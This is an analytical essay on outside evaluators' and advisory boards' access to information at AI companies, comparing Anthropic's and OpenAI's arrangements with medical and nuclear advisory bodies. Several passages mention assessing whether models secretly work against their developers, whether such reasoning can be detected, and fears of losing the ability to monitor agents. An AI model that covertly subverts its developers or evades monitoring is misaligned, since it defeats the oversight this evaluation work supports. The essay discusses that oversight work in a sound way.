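Anthropic kept fairly close to its pledge. In mid-October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The access did not cover customer data, legally privileged information or the internal design of Anthropic's models.

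METR can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without the company's approval. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly question them as long as it does not reveal the redacted material. Anthropic had asked for more control, but a person familiar with the talks told Reuters that the company became more open as they went on. Prospective advisers should therefore probably not accept a company's first offer either.

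Anthropic also encourages employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. This is valuable because an engineer who notices a problem can assume she may mention it to METR unless it falls into a forbidden category.

Other evaluators get less from Anthropic. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who will receive more information than SecureBio and can publish without permission, subject to redactions they can challenge. An advisory board would fit well in this tier because it needs information and the right to speak publicly, but has little need for an employee's laptop.

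Anthropic compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. Unlike those banks, Anthropic chose its evaluator. It does require evaluators to be independent, which means they cannot own its shares or receive its funding, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*.

OpenAI signed its agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research would assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers. Transluce would judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire would analyse what happens inside the models during training.

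The commentator thezvi quotes the announcements at length, and UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* adds details about Apollo. The table combines these with Mother Jones' account. A checkpoint is a version of a model saved partway through training.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models; checkpoints | Checkpoints from the largest reinforcement learning run | Selected public and unreleased models | Internal workings of models |
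| Data | Code, training data, test results, records of flagged behaviour | Transcripts and monitoring records from the same run | Alignment tests and results; safety documents | Training runs; otherwise unclear |
| Staff access | Employees OpenAI has authorised | Unclear | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for 2027 | Unclear |
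| Redaction | Confidential material, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Publication | Two reports | Unclear | Findings, except on internal-only models | Findings as the work progresses |

These terms are generous by the standards of 2025. Apollo's four months are about four times the minimum in the European code, and Goodfire may have close to AL3 access. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme at OpenAI, said the company was sharing "some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

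Outside assessors still have much narrower access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told the American broadcaster NPR that none of the four assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment was "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed, which would have covered misalignment more broadly. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI fired that autumn, had seen outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's public promise, and nobody had a good answer.

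OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. This is a fair description of a pilot, but Altman had promised more. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. For advisers, this is probably the most important omission. METR can publish on this subject at Anthropic. A board could too, without much technical skill, if it had the company's written commitments and the records of what staff did.

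### Approved contacts and attestation at Apollo

Apollo's six researchers will test four claims about OpenAI's models: that training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions, that demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI chooses which employees may discuss confidential matters with Apollo, although Apollo can suggest candidates. Apollo must work on OpenAI's computers and keep a record of formal conversations, Infobae reported. These rules would help OpenAI trace a leak, but they might discourage employees from giving Apollo bad news. In October, METR had proposed that AI developers allow private interviews with staff.

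Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it on their word alone. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team turned off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can look for independent proof, such as a gap in the system's logs, or ask OpenAI to attest that the gap occurred. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but it cannot repeat what the engineer said.

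Readers would learn something from such a refusal, though less than Milgrom's buyer learns from a silent salesman. They would not know which fact OpenAI had declined to confirm, and it might have declined because the engineer was wrong or because her remark involved a trade secret. Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. OpenAI could often guess who had spoken from a list of approved contacts and a record of their conversations.

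OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo will struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps this promise, because an embarrassing test record may well contain intellectual property.

Apollo's right to describe the limits of its assessment is better protection because it does not depend on OpenAI's motives. Apollo can list the questions it could not assess and explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them. A company could give an advisory board the same right with very little risk to its secrets.

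### The dispute over Apollo's scope

In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media that OpenAI had interpreted the assessment's scope as only one part of one model's training. According to Infobae, outside experts told TechCrunch that this narrow scope would prevent Apollo from credibly judging whether OpenAI's systems act as their developers intend.

OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the initial access the company planned to give. Chen said evaluators had access to the company's largest training run so far, including its transcripts and monitors, as well as contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. He was disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence decisions while talks continued.

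Chen's reply does not contradict Meinke's main point. OpenAI's largest training run is one run, and Chen confirmed that he meant a reinforcement learning run, which is only one part of training. His description also closely matches what OpenAI had assigned to METR in November. Their actual disagreement may be about whether this was Apollo's full scope or a starting point. The November announcement partly supports Chen, because it divided Apollo's work into two stages. But for the first stage OpenAI promised "selected public and unreleased models", which means more than one.

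Only some of Apollo's four claims concern training. Records from a single training run could show whether OpenAI had rewarded subversive behaviour during that run, but not whether other models had attempted such behaviour while employees were using them.

In a memo, Nightingale also called the access insufficient and predicted that Apollo would probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. That prediction is likely to be right for at least some of the claims if the scope stays as Meinke described it. However, neither side has publicly identified a request that OpenAI refused, and OpenAI has not said which part of Meinke's statement was inaccurate. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the two organisations disagree.

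Meinke could at least argue this in public. Under the contract excerpts OpenAI published in 2025, a tester could have breached an agreement by revealing its terms. The dispute also shows that the two sides negotiating access can take a phrase such as "relevant training data" to mean different records. An adviser would be wise to get a list of specific documents before she agrees to serve.

### The dismissed researchers

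Outside evaluators also depend on employees willing to help them. Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI fired him around the beginning of October, along with Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

OpenAI suspected three of its researchers of leaking information about its models' internal designs to an outside AI safety researcher, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal report. Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with the outside researcher on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI dismissed all three a week later.

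OpenAI said three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The company added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that it had not fired them for raising safety concerns.

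The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, but did not specify what he had said or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post that The Indian Express quotes in *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

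Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied leaking intellectual property. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that, according to the researchers' letter, he had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. All three fired researchers say they never received a written explanation of which information they had allegedly mishandled.

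These accounts are partly compatible. Talking to METR could have been Korbak's job, and he could still have told someone there more than OpenAI allowed. Many people use disappearing messages routinely, though they may look suspicious to a security team. OpenAI has not published its evidence, and its statement does not name METR, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it protected a real secret or punished inconvenient employees.

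OpenAI may have good reasons to keep personnel matters private. But its remaining employees do not know exactly what the three did wrong, so they cannot tell what is safe to discuss with evaluators. A written list of forbidden subjects, like the one Anthropic announced for METR, would protect the company's secrets while letting employees talk freely about everything else.

### What METR could publish about Anthropic

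On 5 November, METR published a report on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Work on the report began well before Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, and the company treats the report and the access as separate. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied data on training, computing power and the performance of unreleased models, and interviewed staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR understood that the codenames it received for the unreleased models were not the ones Anthropic used internally, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

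METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had reported a speedup of 1.7 times on its benchmark index when it released the model Haiku 5.5, and METR got 1.9 after adding internal data on newer models that the public had not seen.

METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic published in August. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Someone who read only the public version could not have discovered this. An advisory board could make the same comparison if it had a right to see the private version of anything the company publishes about safety.

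Anthropic had the right to redact all non-public information from METR's report, and it removed much of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR could freely publish its overall conclusions about risk. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, according to METR's summary, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss.

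Anthropic's redactions matter most where METR was least certain. METR saw no sign of major obstacles that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but said it was not confident about this and had changed its mind several times during the assessment. Readers can't judge the question for themselves because Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

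METR admitted that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal, so how far its findings can be trusted depends partly on its independence. METR depends on donations and does not accept payment for assessing AI companies' risks. But it accepts free access to models and free tokens, the units in which companies measure model use, and uses them for its own research as well as for evaluations. This gives the companies some leverage over METR, though probably less than a fee would.

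A right to contest redactions also has a gap, because it does not cover evidence that a company leaves out of a report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report that Anthropic issued in February. Anthropic had no specific redactions on which it wanted METR's opinion. But the report relied heavily on evidence that the public could not see, including internal tests and a survey about the use of Anthropic's models, and only summarized the results. METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out. Advisers who negotiate a right to challenge redactions should also ask for the underlying material.

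### When a trade secret is also a safety problem

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the company had "redacted a lot" from METR's November report and that this made the work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his explanation that the details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and might also show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

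The argument about other developers is a legitimate safety argument, though also a convenient one for a company that was about to sell shares to the public. It is a good reason to keep research methods out of a published report, but a much weaker one for withholding them from advisers who have agreed to confidentiality. It does not apply to facts such as the number of incidents or whether a team completed its safety tests.

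Companies also worry that evaluators will take proprietary information to rivals. Charnock and colleagues note that people who review several companies may pass on what they have learned without meaning to. This is a reasonable concern, since METR has worked with at least four competing developers. Evaluators who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may also be able to work out its size and parts of its design. Companies can reduce both risks by giving each evaluator only the information her task requires and by logging the files she opens.

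Most of these risks are smaller for an advisory board. A member who advises one company and reads incident reports in a supervised room cannot reconstruct a model from them. The reports might still reveal a weakness that an attacker could use, so the company could reasonably remove the technical instructions and keep what happened, how serious it was and what staff did about it.

Model architecture is the hardest case. Anthropic withholds it even from METR because the company considers the risk of a leak too high, and model design is also one of OpenAI's most closely guarded secrets. Yet the researchers OpenAI fired say they had warned the company about possible new architectures that could make AI systems more capable but harder to understand or control. If they are right, an evaluator who cannot ask about architecture might miss the most important safety decision in a new model.

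A company could answer part of this concern without revealing the design. Before adopting a new architecture, it could attest in writing whether staff could still read and monitor the model's reasoning as well as before. It could later let an evaluator test that claim on the finished model. An advisory board could ask for the same attestation while the company was still choosing between designs, without seeing any of them.

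## How do advisory bodies in medicine and nuclear safety get their information?

Advisers in medicine and nuclear power usually receive the main evidence before a decision, under standing arrangements that have existed for decades. Outside evaluators at AI companies instead negotiate their access contract by contract. The closest comparisons are the boards that monitor clinical trials, the committees that advise the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and the committee that reviews American nuclear reactors. Like an AI company's advisers, these bodies normally make recommendations to whoever makes the final decision.

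### Who sees the results of a clinical trial

In a typical drug trial, researchers randomly assign participants to the drug or a placebo. Neither the participants nor their doctors know who received which, and the sponsoring company usually keeps this from its own staff too. The secrecy stops people's hopes for the drug from affecting how they report symptoms or run the trial, but someone still has to check whether the drug is harming participants.

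In medicine, a data and safety monitoring board gets a clinical trial's results from a statistician who is not running the trial and who splits them by treatment group. KFF Health News describes such boards as independent medical experts who provide "an extra screen of data". The members discuss the results in private and recommend that the sponsor continue the trial, change it or stop it.

Suppose a trial gives a drug to half of its 10,000 participants, and 60 of the 10,000 have had heart attacks. The company sees only the total, which may be normal for people of their age, but the board also sees how many of the 60 were taking the drug. If 30 were, there is no sign of a problem, but if 50 were, the board would probably recommend stopping the trial.

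The sponsor normally makes the final decision, but would do so without the figures that persuaded the board. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the sponsor has formal authority and the board has much of the real authority. The sponsor agrees to this arrangement before the trial starts, when it has no bad results to hide.

### AstraZeneca's outdated figures

On 22 March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its Covid-19 vaccine had been 79% effective against symptomatic disease in its US trial. The figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases among 32,449 participants, according to BioSpace's *U.S. Officials*. Late that day, the trial's monitoring board told the company and two government agencies that it was concerned about the announcement. One of the agencies, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), made the board's concern public soon after midnight. NIAID said AstraZeneca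 may have used outdated information, giving an "incomplete view of the efficacy data", as Gale (2021) reported for Bloomberg.

In its letter, the board put the vaccine's efficacy at 69% to 74%, according to ContagionLive's *NIAID, Review Board Challenges New AstraZeneca COVID-19 Vaccine Data* (2021), which relayed a New York Times report. For every 100 cases in a placebo group, a vaccinated group of the same size would have 21 cases at 79% efficacy and 26 to 31 in the board's range. The vaccine worked well on either estimate. Anthony Fauci, NIAID's director, still thought it was likely to be a very good one, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*.

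AstraZeneca replied within hours that the interim analysis had a planned cut-off of 17 February and that its preliminary review of the fuller results was consistent with that analysis (HCPLive's *AstraZeneca Responds to Outdated Data Claim* (2021)). Planning the cut-off is good practice because it stops a company from choosing the date that makes its product look best. But the data were almost five weeks old when the company announced them, and the board's efficacy estimate was lower than the company's. AstraZeneca agreed to give the board its most recent efficacy data.

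ContagionLive also says the letter accused AstraZeneca of deliberately misleading the public. NIAID's statement was much milder. The company could have followed its plan in good faith and still given people too favourable an impression.

The press release did not disclose that a lower estimate existed. The board could object within a day because it already had data to compare with the announcement. METR later made a similar comparison between the private and public versions of Anthropic's risk report. The board also told a government agency that was free to speak publicly. OpenAI's well-being council had no such agency to tell, and the public learned of its objection to adult mode from unnamed sources.

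### What FDA committees receive

The FDA's advisory committees advise the regulator, not drug companies. Their members include outside medical and scientific experts and representatives of patients, communities and industry (Daval, Teng and colleagues, 2023, *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*).

A company that wants to sell a new drug must first submit its trial results to the FDA. The agency's reviewers examine the application and identify questions they want outside help with, according to McKinsey. The advisory committee usually receives separate briefing papers from the reviewers and the company, and it hears presentations before it votes.

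The FDA's advisers read the company's case alongside an assessment by FDA reviewers who have studied the underlying data. The advisers don't have to find every flaw themselves, and if the company leaves out an awkward result, a reviewer may present it. An AI company's advisers rarely get a second assessment from anyone who has seen the company's records.

The law requires the meetings to be open to the public, with rare exceptions. Daval and colleagues point out that this can make public trial results that would otherwise remain confidential. Members also don't need to negotiate a right to publish their disagreement with the agency, because anybody can watch them vote.

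The FDA still decides what to ask its advisers. Daval and colleagues found that the wording of questions varied a lot, even when the decision was the same, and warned that this may have affected the votes. The advisers voted to wait for further trial results before approval of two cancer drugs, selinexor and olaparib. The FDA approved both before those results were available.

The FDA can also choose not to consult its advisers, in which case the quality of its briefing papers makes no difference. Its prescription drug committees met 50 times in 2012 but only 18 times in 2021. An earlier study that Daval and colleagues cite found that committees reviewed over half of new drugs before approval in 2010, but only 6% in 2021. The agency may have had good reasons, since meetings take a lot of preparation and some applications are straightforward. But a few months after its vaccine committee declined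 to endorse a third Pfizer dose for the general population, the FDA authorised one without consulting the committee again.

### How often the FDA follows the votes

Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared committees' votes on medical products with the FDA's final actions from 2008 to 2015. They studied 376 meetings, of which 271 concerned a product's initial approval, 78 a new use for an existing product and 27 a safety action, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. The FDA went against the committee's recommendation in about 83 cases (22%). In three quarters of these it was more restrictive than its advisers, and in the rest it was less restrictive.

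Disagreement was more common when the committee was divided and when the question was about a product's safety rather than a new approval. Zhang and colleagues found no association with media coverage, statements by members of the public or advisers' conflicts of interest.

Daval and colleagues studied prescription drugs from 2010 to 2021 and found more agreement, but the disagreements mostly went the other way.

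| | Zhang and colleagues | Daval and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 2008–2015 | 2010–2021 |
| Votes compared with decisions | 376 | 298 |
| Agreement | 78% | 88% |
| Most disagreements | FDA stricter than its advisers | FDA more lenient than its advisers |
| Decisions counted | Within a year of the vote | Up to November 2022 |

The difference in direction comes largely from how long the researchers waited after the vote. A year after the vote, the FDA had approved 85% of the new drugs that the committees supported and declined to approve 88% of those they opposed. By November 2022, it had approved a third of the opposed drugs, excluding those that a committee had reconsidered. The median time to approval was 700 days after a negative vote, compared with 74 days after a positive one.

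A company can use those two years to run another trial, so a late approval does not always mean that the FDA overruled its advisers. But the agency held a second vote on only eight new drugs in the whole period, and most advisers who had voted against a drug never got to assess the later evidence. AI companies could easily create the same problem by asking advisers about a feature, postponing it, and launching a revised version a year later without telling them.

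### Does agreement show influence?

An agreement rate of 88% does not prove that the FDA acted because of the votes. Votes and decisions would sometimes agree even if they were unrelated, because committees support most new drugs and the FDA approves most of them. Based on Daval and colleagues' figures for the first year, chance alone would produce agreement in about 55% of cases. The actual rate was 86%, so the votes and decisions are clearly connected.

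The advisers and the FDA's staff may agree simply because they study the same trials. If each group independently reaches the correct conclusion 93% of the time, they will agree on about 87% of drugs (0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07), even if nobody at the agency looks at the advisers' vote.

Daval and colleagues suggest that the advisers may persuade the FDA, predict what it was going to do anyway, or serve on a committee that the agency organised to favour the decision it wanted. A better test would record what officials intended before each meeting and count how often they changed their minds. Without that record, the figures can't establish whether the advice changed the FDA's decisions, and the timing of OpenAI's decision on adult mode has the same weakness.

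A low rate of agreement between the FDA and its advisory committees wouldn't prove that the committees' advice was useless. FDA staff may prepare a more careful case because they expect public questions, which would improve the agency's decisions without changing how often those decisions match the committees' votes.

When the FDA rejects its advisers' recommendations, the public can see it. In 2021 it approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, despite its advisory committee's nearly unanimous vote against the drug, and members of the committee resigned. Daval and colleagues think the criticism that followed shows how an agency damages its reputation when it overrules advisers without adequate justification. An AI company that overrules its advisers in private avoids that damage.

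### The reactor committee's access to documents

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviews the safety of nuclear reactors for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses them. Congress gave the committee legal standing in 1957. Under the U.S. Code's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards; composition; tenure; duties; compensation*, the commissioners appoint up to 15 members for four-year terms, and the committee chooses its own chair. It is independent of the NRC's staff and reports directly to the commissioners, according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*.

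The FDA can choose not to consult its advisers, but the U.S. Code's *License applications* requires the committee to review every application to build or operate a commercial nuclear plant. The committee's report becomes part of the application's official record, and the public can read it unless the contents are classified.

Much of the committee's evidence comes from licence applicants, whom the same law requires to give the NRC technical details of the plant and to make their statements under oath or affirmation. The NRC can demand further written statements at any time until the licence expires. The committee does not have these powers, so it depends on the NRC to use them and to share what it learns. But the NRC is not selling the reactor, so it has less reason than the manufacturer to hide a flaw in it.

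The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Bylaws* (2026) say that a responsible review requires adequate documents "in a timely fashion". An urgent matter whose papers are late goes on the agenda only if the chair agrees. Since the law requires the committee to report on a new plant, the members could in principle delay a licence by waiting for the documents, much as Kolter's committee delayed OpenAI's models.

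Members may also meet NRC staff in private to discuss decisions the agency has not yet made. This gives members advance notice and lets staff speak more freely than they might in public.

An applicant can check a draft report for trade secrets and factual errors, but under the bylaws this review is not for commenting on the substance. Members who disagree with the final report can attach their own comments, which colleagues may endorse. If the committee decides not to pursue a safety concern, a member can still write to the commissioners about it as an individual. An AI company could adopt all these rules without giving its advisers any new power over its products.

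The committee also has considerable resources. The NRC's *Charter for the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, filed in December 2022, estimated that the committee would cost $6 million a year and need the equivalent of about 27 full-time staff. It also estimated about 10 full committee meetings and about 50 subcommittee meetings a year. By comparison, Axon's ethics board held two official meetings a year.

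There seems to be no count of how often the NRC follows the committee's advice. Former commissioner Merrifield told Congress that the committee had been very valuable when commissioners were struggling with a technical issue and wanted a second opinion (Subcommittee on Energy, *Energy Subcommittee Holds Hearing on Nuclear Energy Licensing Reform*). One commissioner's recollection is weak evidence of influence, but he was supporting a proposal to narrow the committee's work, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate its usefulness.

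### What the law protects

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reduce the staff and functions of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards to the minimum the law requires. He also told the committee to focus its licence reviews on "truly novel or noteworthy" issues (Federal Register, 2025). The committee's 2022 charter allowed it to begin reviews on its own initiative, but under its 2026 bylaws it advises on the hazards of existing plants only when the commissioners tell it to.

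A rule the NRC published in November 2026 would go further, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). The committee would no longer automatically review applications to renew a reactor's licence or regularly review the NRC's safety research. It would also lose its right to recommend a new regulation and receive a response within 90 days. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by 17 December.

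The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, argues that the change will focus the committee's expertise "where it matters most", and the committee's chair has also spoken in favour of it. Their case is reasonable, because experts who spend less time on familiar designs have more time for new ones. But an old reactor of a familiar design can deteriorate in unfamiliar ways, and advisers who examine only what the agency refers to them are less likely to notice. The loss of the 90-day response is harder to justify, because the agency can answer a recommendation without accepting it.

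The law still prevents the president and the NRC from ending the committee's central job, reviewing new commercial reactors, without Congress. In November, the House of Representatives passed a bill on the committee's role (Keith, 2026, *House Passes Four Nuclear Bills, Advances Fuel Measures*). One supporter said it would direct the committee towards new, safety-significant issues of reactor design that it had not already considered (Subcommittee on Energy, *Energy Subcommittee Advances Six Bills to Support Safe and Reliable Nuclear Power*). The Senate had not acted on the bill when the NRC published its rule. Google, by contrast, announced and dissolved its AI council within a week and needed nobody else's consent.

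### Would the same arrangements work at AI companies?

These bodies operate under conditions that most AI companies' advisers lack.

| Condition | Trial monitoring board | FDA committee | Reactor committee | Typical AI advisory board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to supply evidence | Trial's own rules | Company must give the FDA its trial results | Applicant must answer the NRC | Whatever the company promises |
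| Measure of harm | Illness and death in each group | Benefits and risks found in trials | Reactor safety standards | Seldom agreed |
| Decision point | Reviews planned in advance | Usually before approval | Before construction and operation | At best, before release |
| Who receives the advice | Sponsor, and sometimes a government agency | Regulator | Regulator | Company's management |

Monitoring boards depend less on legal compulsion than the other bodies do. US law requires these boards for only a few kinds of trial, but companies use them in many others, partly because doctors and regulators would distrust the results without them. An AI company could accept similar terms by contract. But a drug company that conceals its data may never get permission to sell the drug, whereas nobody in the United States needs a licence to release a new AI model.

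An agreed measure of harm would be easiest to create for consumer products. For example, a company could offer a new version of its companion chatbot to half of the adults who volunteer for a study, and the old version to the rest. An outside board could see how often each group's conversations showed signs of a suicidal crisis and recommend withdrawing the new version if the difference passed a limit set beforehand.

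A monitoring board would fix a weakness in the earlier release example, where the advisers agreed on a rule but could not tell whether the company had followed it. The board would see the result that triggered the rule, so the company could not deny that it had been triggered, though it could still refuse to stop.

A trial of this kind would be useless for rare catastrophes. Ordinary users' conversations will not show whether a model could help a terrorist make a pathogen, and nobody should wait for people to be harmed to find out. Nuclear safety is a better comparison, because engineers judge reactors largely by calculation and by testing parts of the design rather than from records of meltdowns. The reactor committee's members have included specialists in severe accidents, heat transfer and the behaviour of materials. AI researchers cannot yet explain as reliably how their models fail,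 so AI advisers with the same documents and legal standing as the committee would still be less certain of their conclusions.

The law requires one nuclear safety review before construction and another before operation, so the committee can object while a design still exists only on paper. An AI company that consults its advisers only just before a release skips the earlier review. The closest equivalent to a construction review would take place before a large training run or before staff first use a new model internally.

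AI companies change their models too often for a part-time board to examine every version. They could limit the board's reviews to new capabilities, new model designs and new kinds of use, as the NRC plans to focus its committee on novel issues. But somebody must decide what counts as novel, and a company in a hurry will tend to judge its latest model too similar to the previous one to need review. Its advisers would need a list of the changes it considered too minor to show them.

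AI companies' advisers have no regulator to receive their advice, and this gap is the hardest to fill. They usually report to the executives whose plans they may want to stop, and those executives can ignore them without having to tell anyone else.

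## What does an adviser's resignation tell outsiders?

An adviser overruled by an AI company can still resign, and outsiders may treat her departure as a warning. How seriously they should take it depends mostly on what she knew and why she left, which they can't learn from the resignation alone.

### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, describes two ways to respond to an organisation that is getting worse: "voice", which means complaining and trying to change it, and "exit", which means leaving. An adviser uses voice when she objects to a launch at a meeting, and exits when she resigns.

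Hirschman saw that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave and would also have complained most effectively. If the most worried member of an eight-person board resigns, the remaining seven are on average more content with the company, and its managers will face less criticism at the next meeting. Loyalty delays exit, which gives voice more time to work but can also keep a critic in place long after managers have stopped listening. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but stayed in the US government, where colleagues came to expect their objections and discount them.

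An adviser who resigns is as exposed to a dangerous AI model as everyone else, whereas a customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it. Her resignation is useful mainly if she keeps raising her concerns outside the company. If she leaves silently, she loses her influence inside it and gains little in return.

Company directors face a similar choice. In a checklist for directors who disagree with a company's strategy, the law firm Perkins Coie (2024) asks whether they can still be an effective voice or whether their constant dissent no longer serves shareholders. The firm recommends that those who resign do so in a "clear and amicable" manner. An adviser who leaves over safety may find this hard, because a clear description of a danger rarely sounds amicable.

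### When is a resignation credible?

The economist Michael Spence asked in *Job Market Signaling* (1973) how employers can identify able workers when everyone claims to be able. In his model, a qualification can identify them even if the course teaches nothing useful, because able people find it easier to complete. A signal is credible when it is worth sending if true but not if false.

An adviser's resignation can meet this condition. Suppose she values her post at 3 units, for the fee, the contacts and the prestige. If the company is hiding a serious safety problem, there is a 50% chance that it will become public while she serves, and she would then lose 10 units of reputation. Her expected loss from staying is 5 units, which is more than the post is worth to her, so she resigns. If there is no problem, she expects to lose nothing by staying and keeps the post.

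The result depends heavily on how much she values the post. If it were worth 6 units to her, she would stay even if she knew about the problem, but if she barely valued it, she might leave a safe company after one irritating meeting.

Real advisers are less predictable than this, so outsiders have to think in probabilities. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem. The company's adviser, who sees its test results and incident reports, has a 30% chance of resigning if there is a problem and a 3% chance if there isn't.

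Of 1,000 such companies, 100 are hiding a problem, and 30 of their advisers resign. Another 27 advisers resign from the other 900 companies. So 30 of the 57 resignations, or about 53%, come from companies that are hiding a problem. When an adviser resigns, outsiders should therefore raise their estimate of the probability of a hidden problem from 10% to about 53%.

If the adviser stays, outsiders should lower their estimate of the chance of a serious problem only slightly, to about 7%, because 70 of the 943 advisers who stay are at companies with a problem. A company that presents its experts' continued service as evidence of safety is therefore claiming too much. If the adviser were known to resign over 80% of serious problems, her staying would be better evidence and would lower the estimate to about 2%.

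### What if the adviser knew nothing?

An adviser who never sees the company's evidence cannot react to it. If she is 5% likely to resign whether or not there is a problem, her resignation leaves outsiders' estimate of the chance of a problem unchanged at 10%.

An adviser who resigns may still reveal something important by explaining that the company told her nothing. Outsiders learn that the consultation failed, and that they should not be reassured by the experts who remain on the board, since they probably know no more than she did.

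Her complaint may also be indirect evidence of danger, because companies may withhold more when they have more to hide. Suppose that companies with a serious problem keep their advisers uninformed 60% of the time, and companies without one do so 20% of the time. Of the 1,000 companies, 60 with a problem and 180 without one would have uninformed advisers. Learning that an adviser was uninformed should raise the estimated chance of a serious problem from 10% to 25%, even though she knows nothing about the problem itself.

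As in Milgrom's argument about silence, outsiders first have to know that the company is withholding something, and they normally can't see whether it is. An adviser who asked for a test report and didn't get it can tell them.

An adviser's complaint that a company withheld information is evidence about the safety of its product only if safe and unsafe companies differ in how secretive they are. Otherwise, it shows only that the consultation was bad. A company that fears leaks may refuse to show its advisers anything, however safe its products are. Outsiders learn more if the adviser says exactly what she requested and what reason the company gave for refusing, since refusing to share a model's design is much less suspicious than refusing to say how many incidents there were.

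### What happened after company directors left

Several researchers have studied directors who leave listed companies, but there seem to be no comparable statistics on advisers. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2017), in *Do Independent Director Departures Predict Future Bad Events?*, found that companies did worse after an independent director left unexpectedly. A working-paper version (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) covers 2,282 American companies and 7,154 departures from 1999 to 2010.

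Many of these directors were simply retiring. The researchers therefore predicted each director's chance of leaving from facts such as age, other jobs, meeting attendance and the company's past performance. They counted a departure as a surprise if the director's predicted chance of staying another year was above 75%. About 30% of the departures were surprises.

| Event in the following 12 months | Average rate | Increase after a surprise departure |
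|---|---|---|
| Company corrects its accounts because of irregularities | 1.6% | 0.4 percentage points |
| Shareholders sue, alleging securities fraud | 3.8% | 0.9 percentage points |
| Share price falls extremely sharply in one month | 13.8% | 1.3 percentage points |
| Any of these, or an acquisition that investors dislike | 18.8% | 3.1 percentage points |

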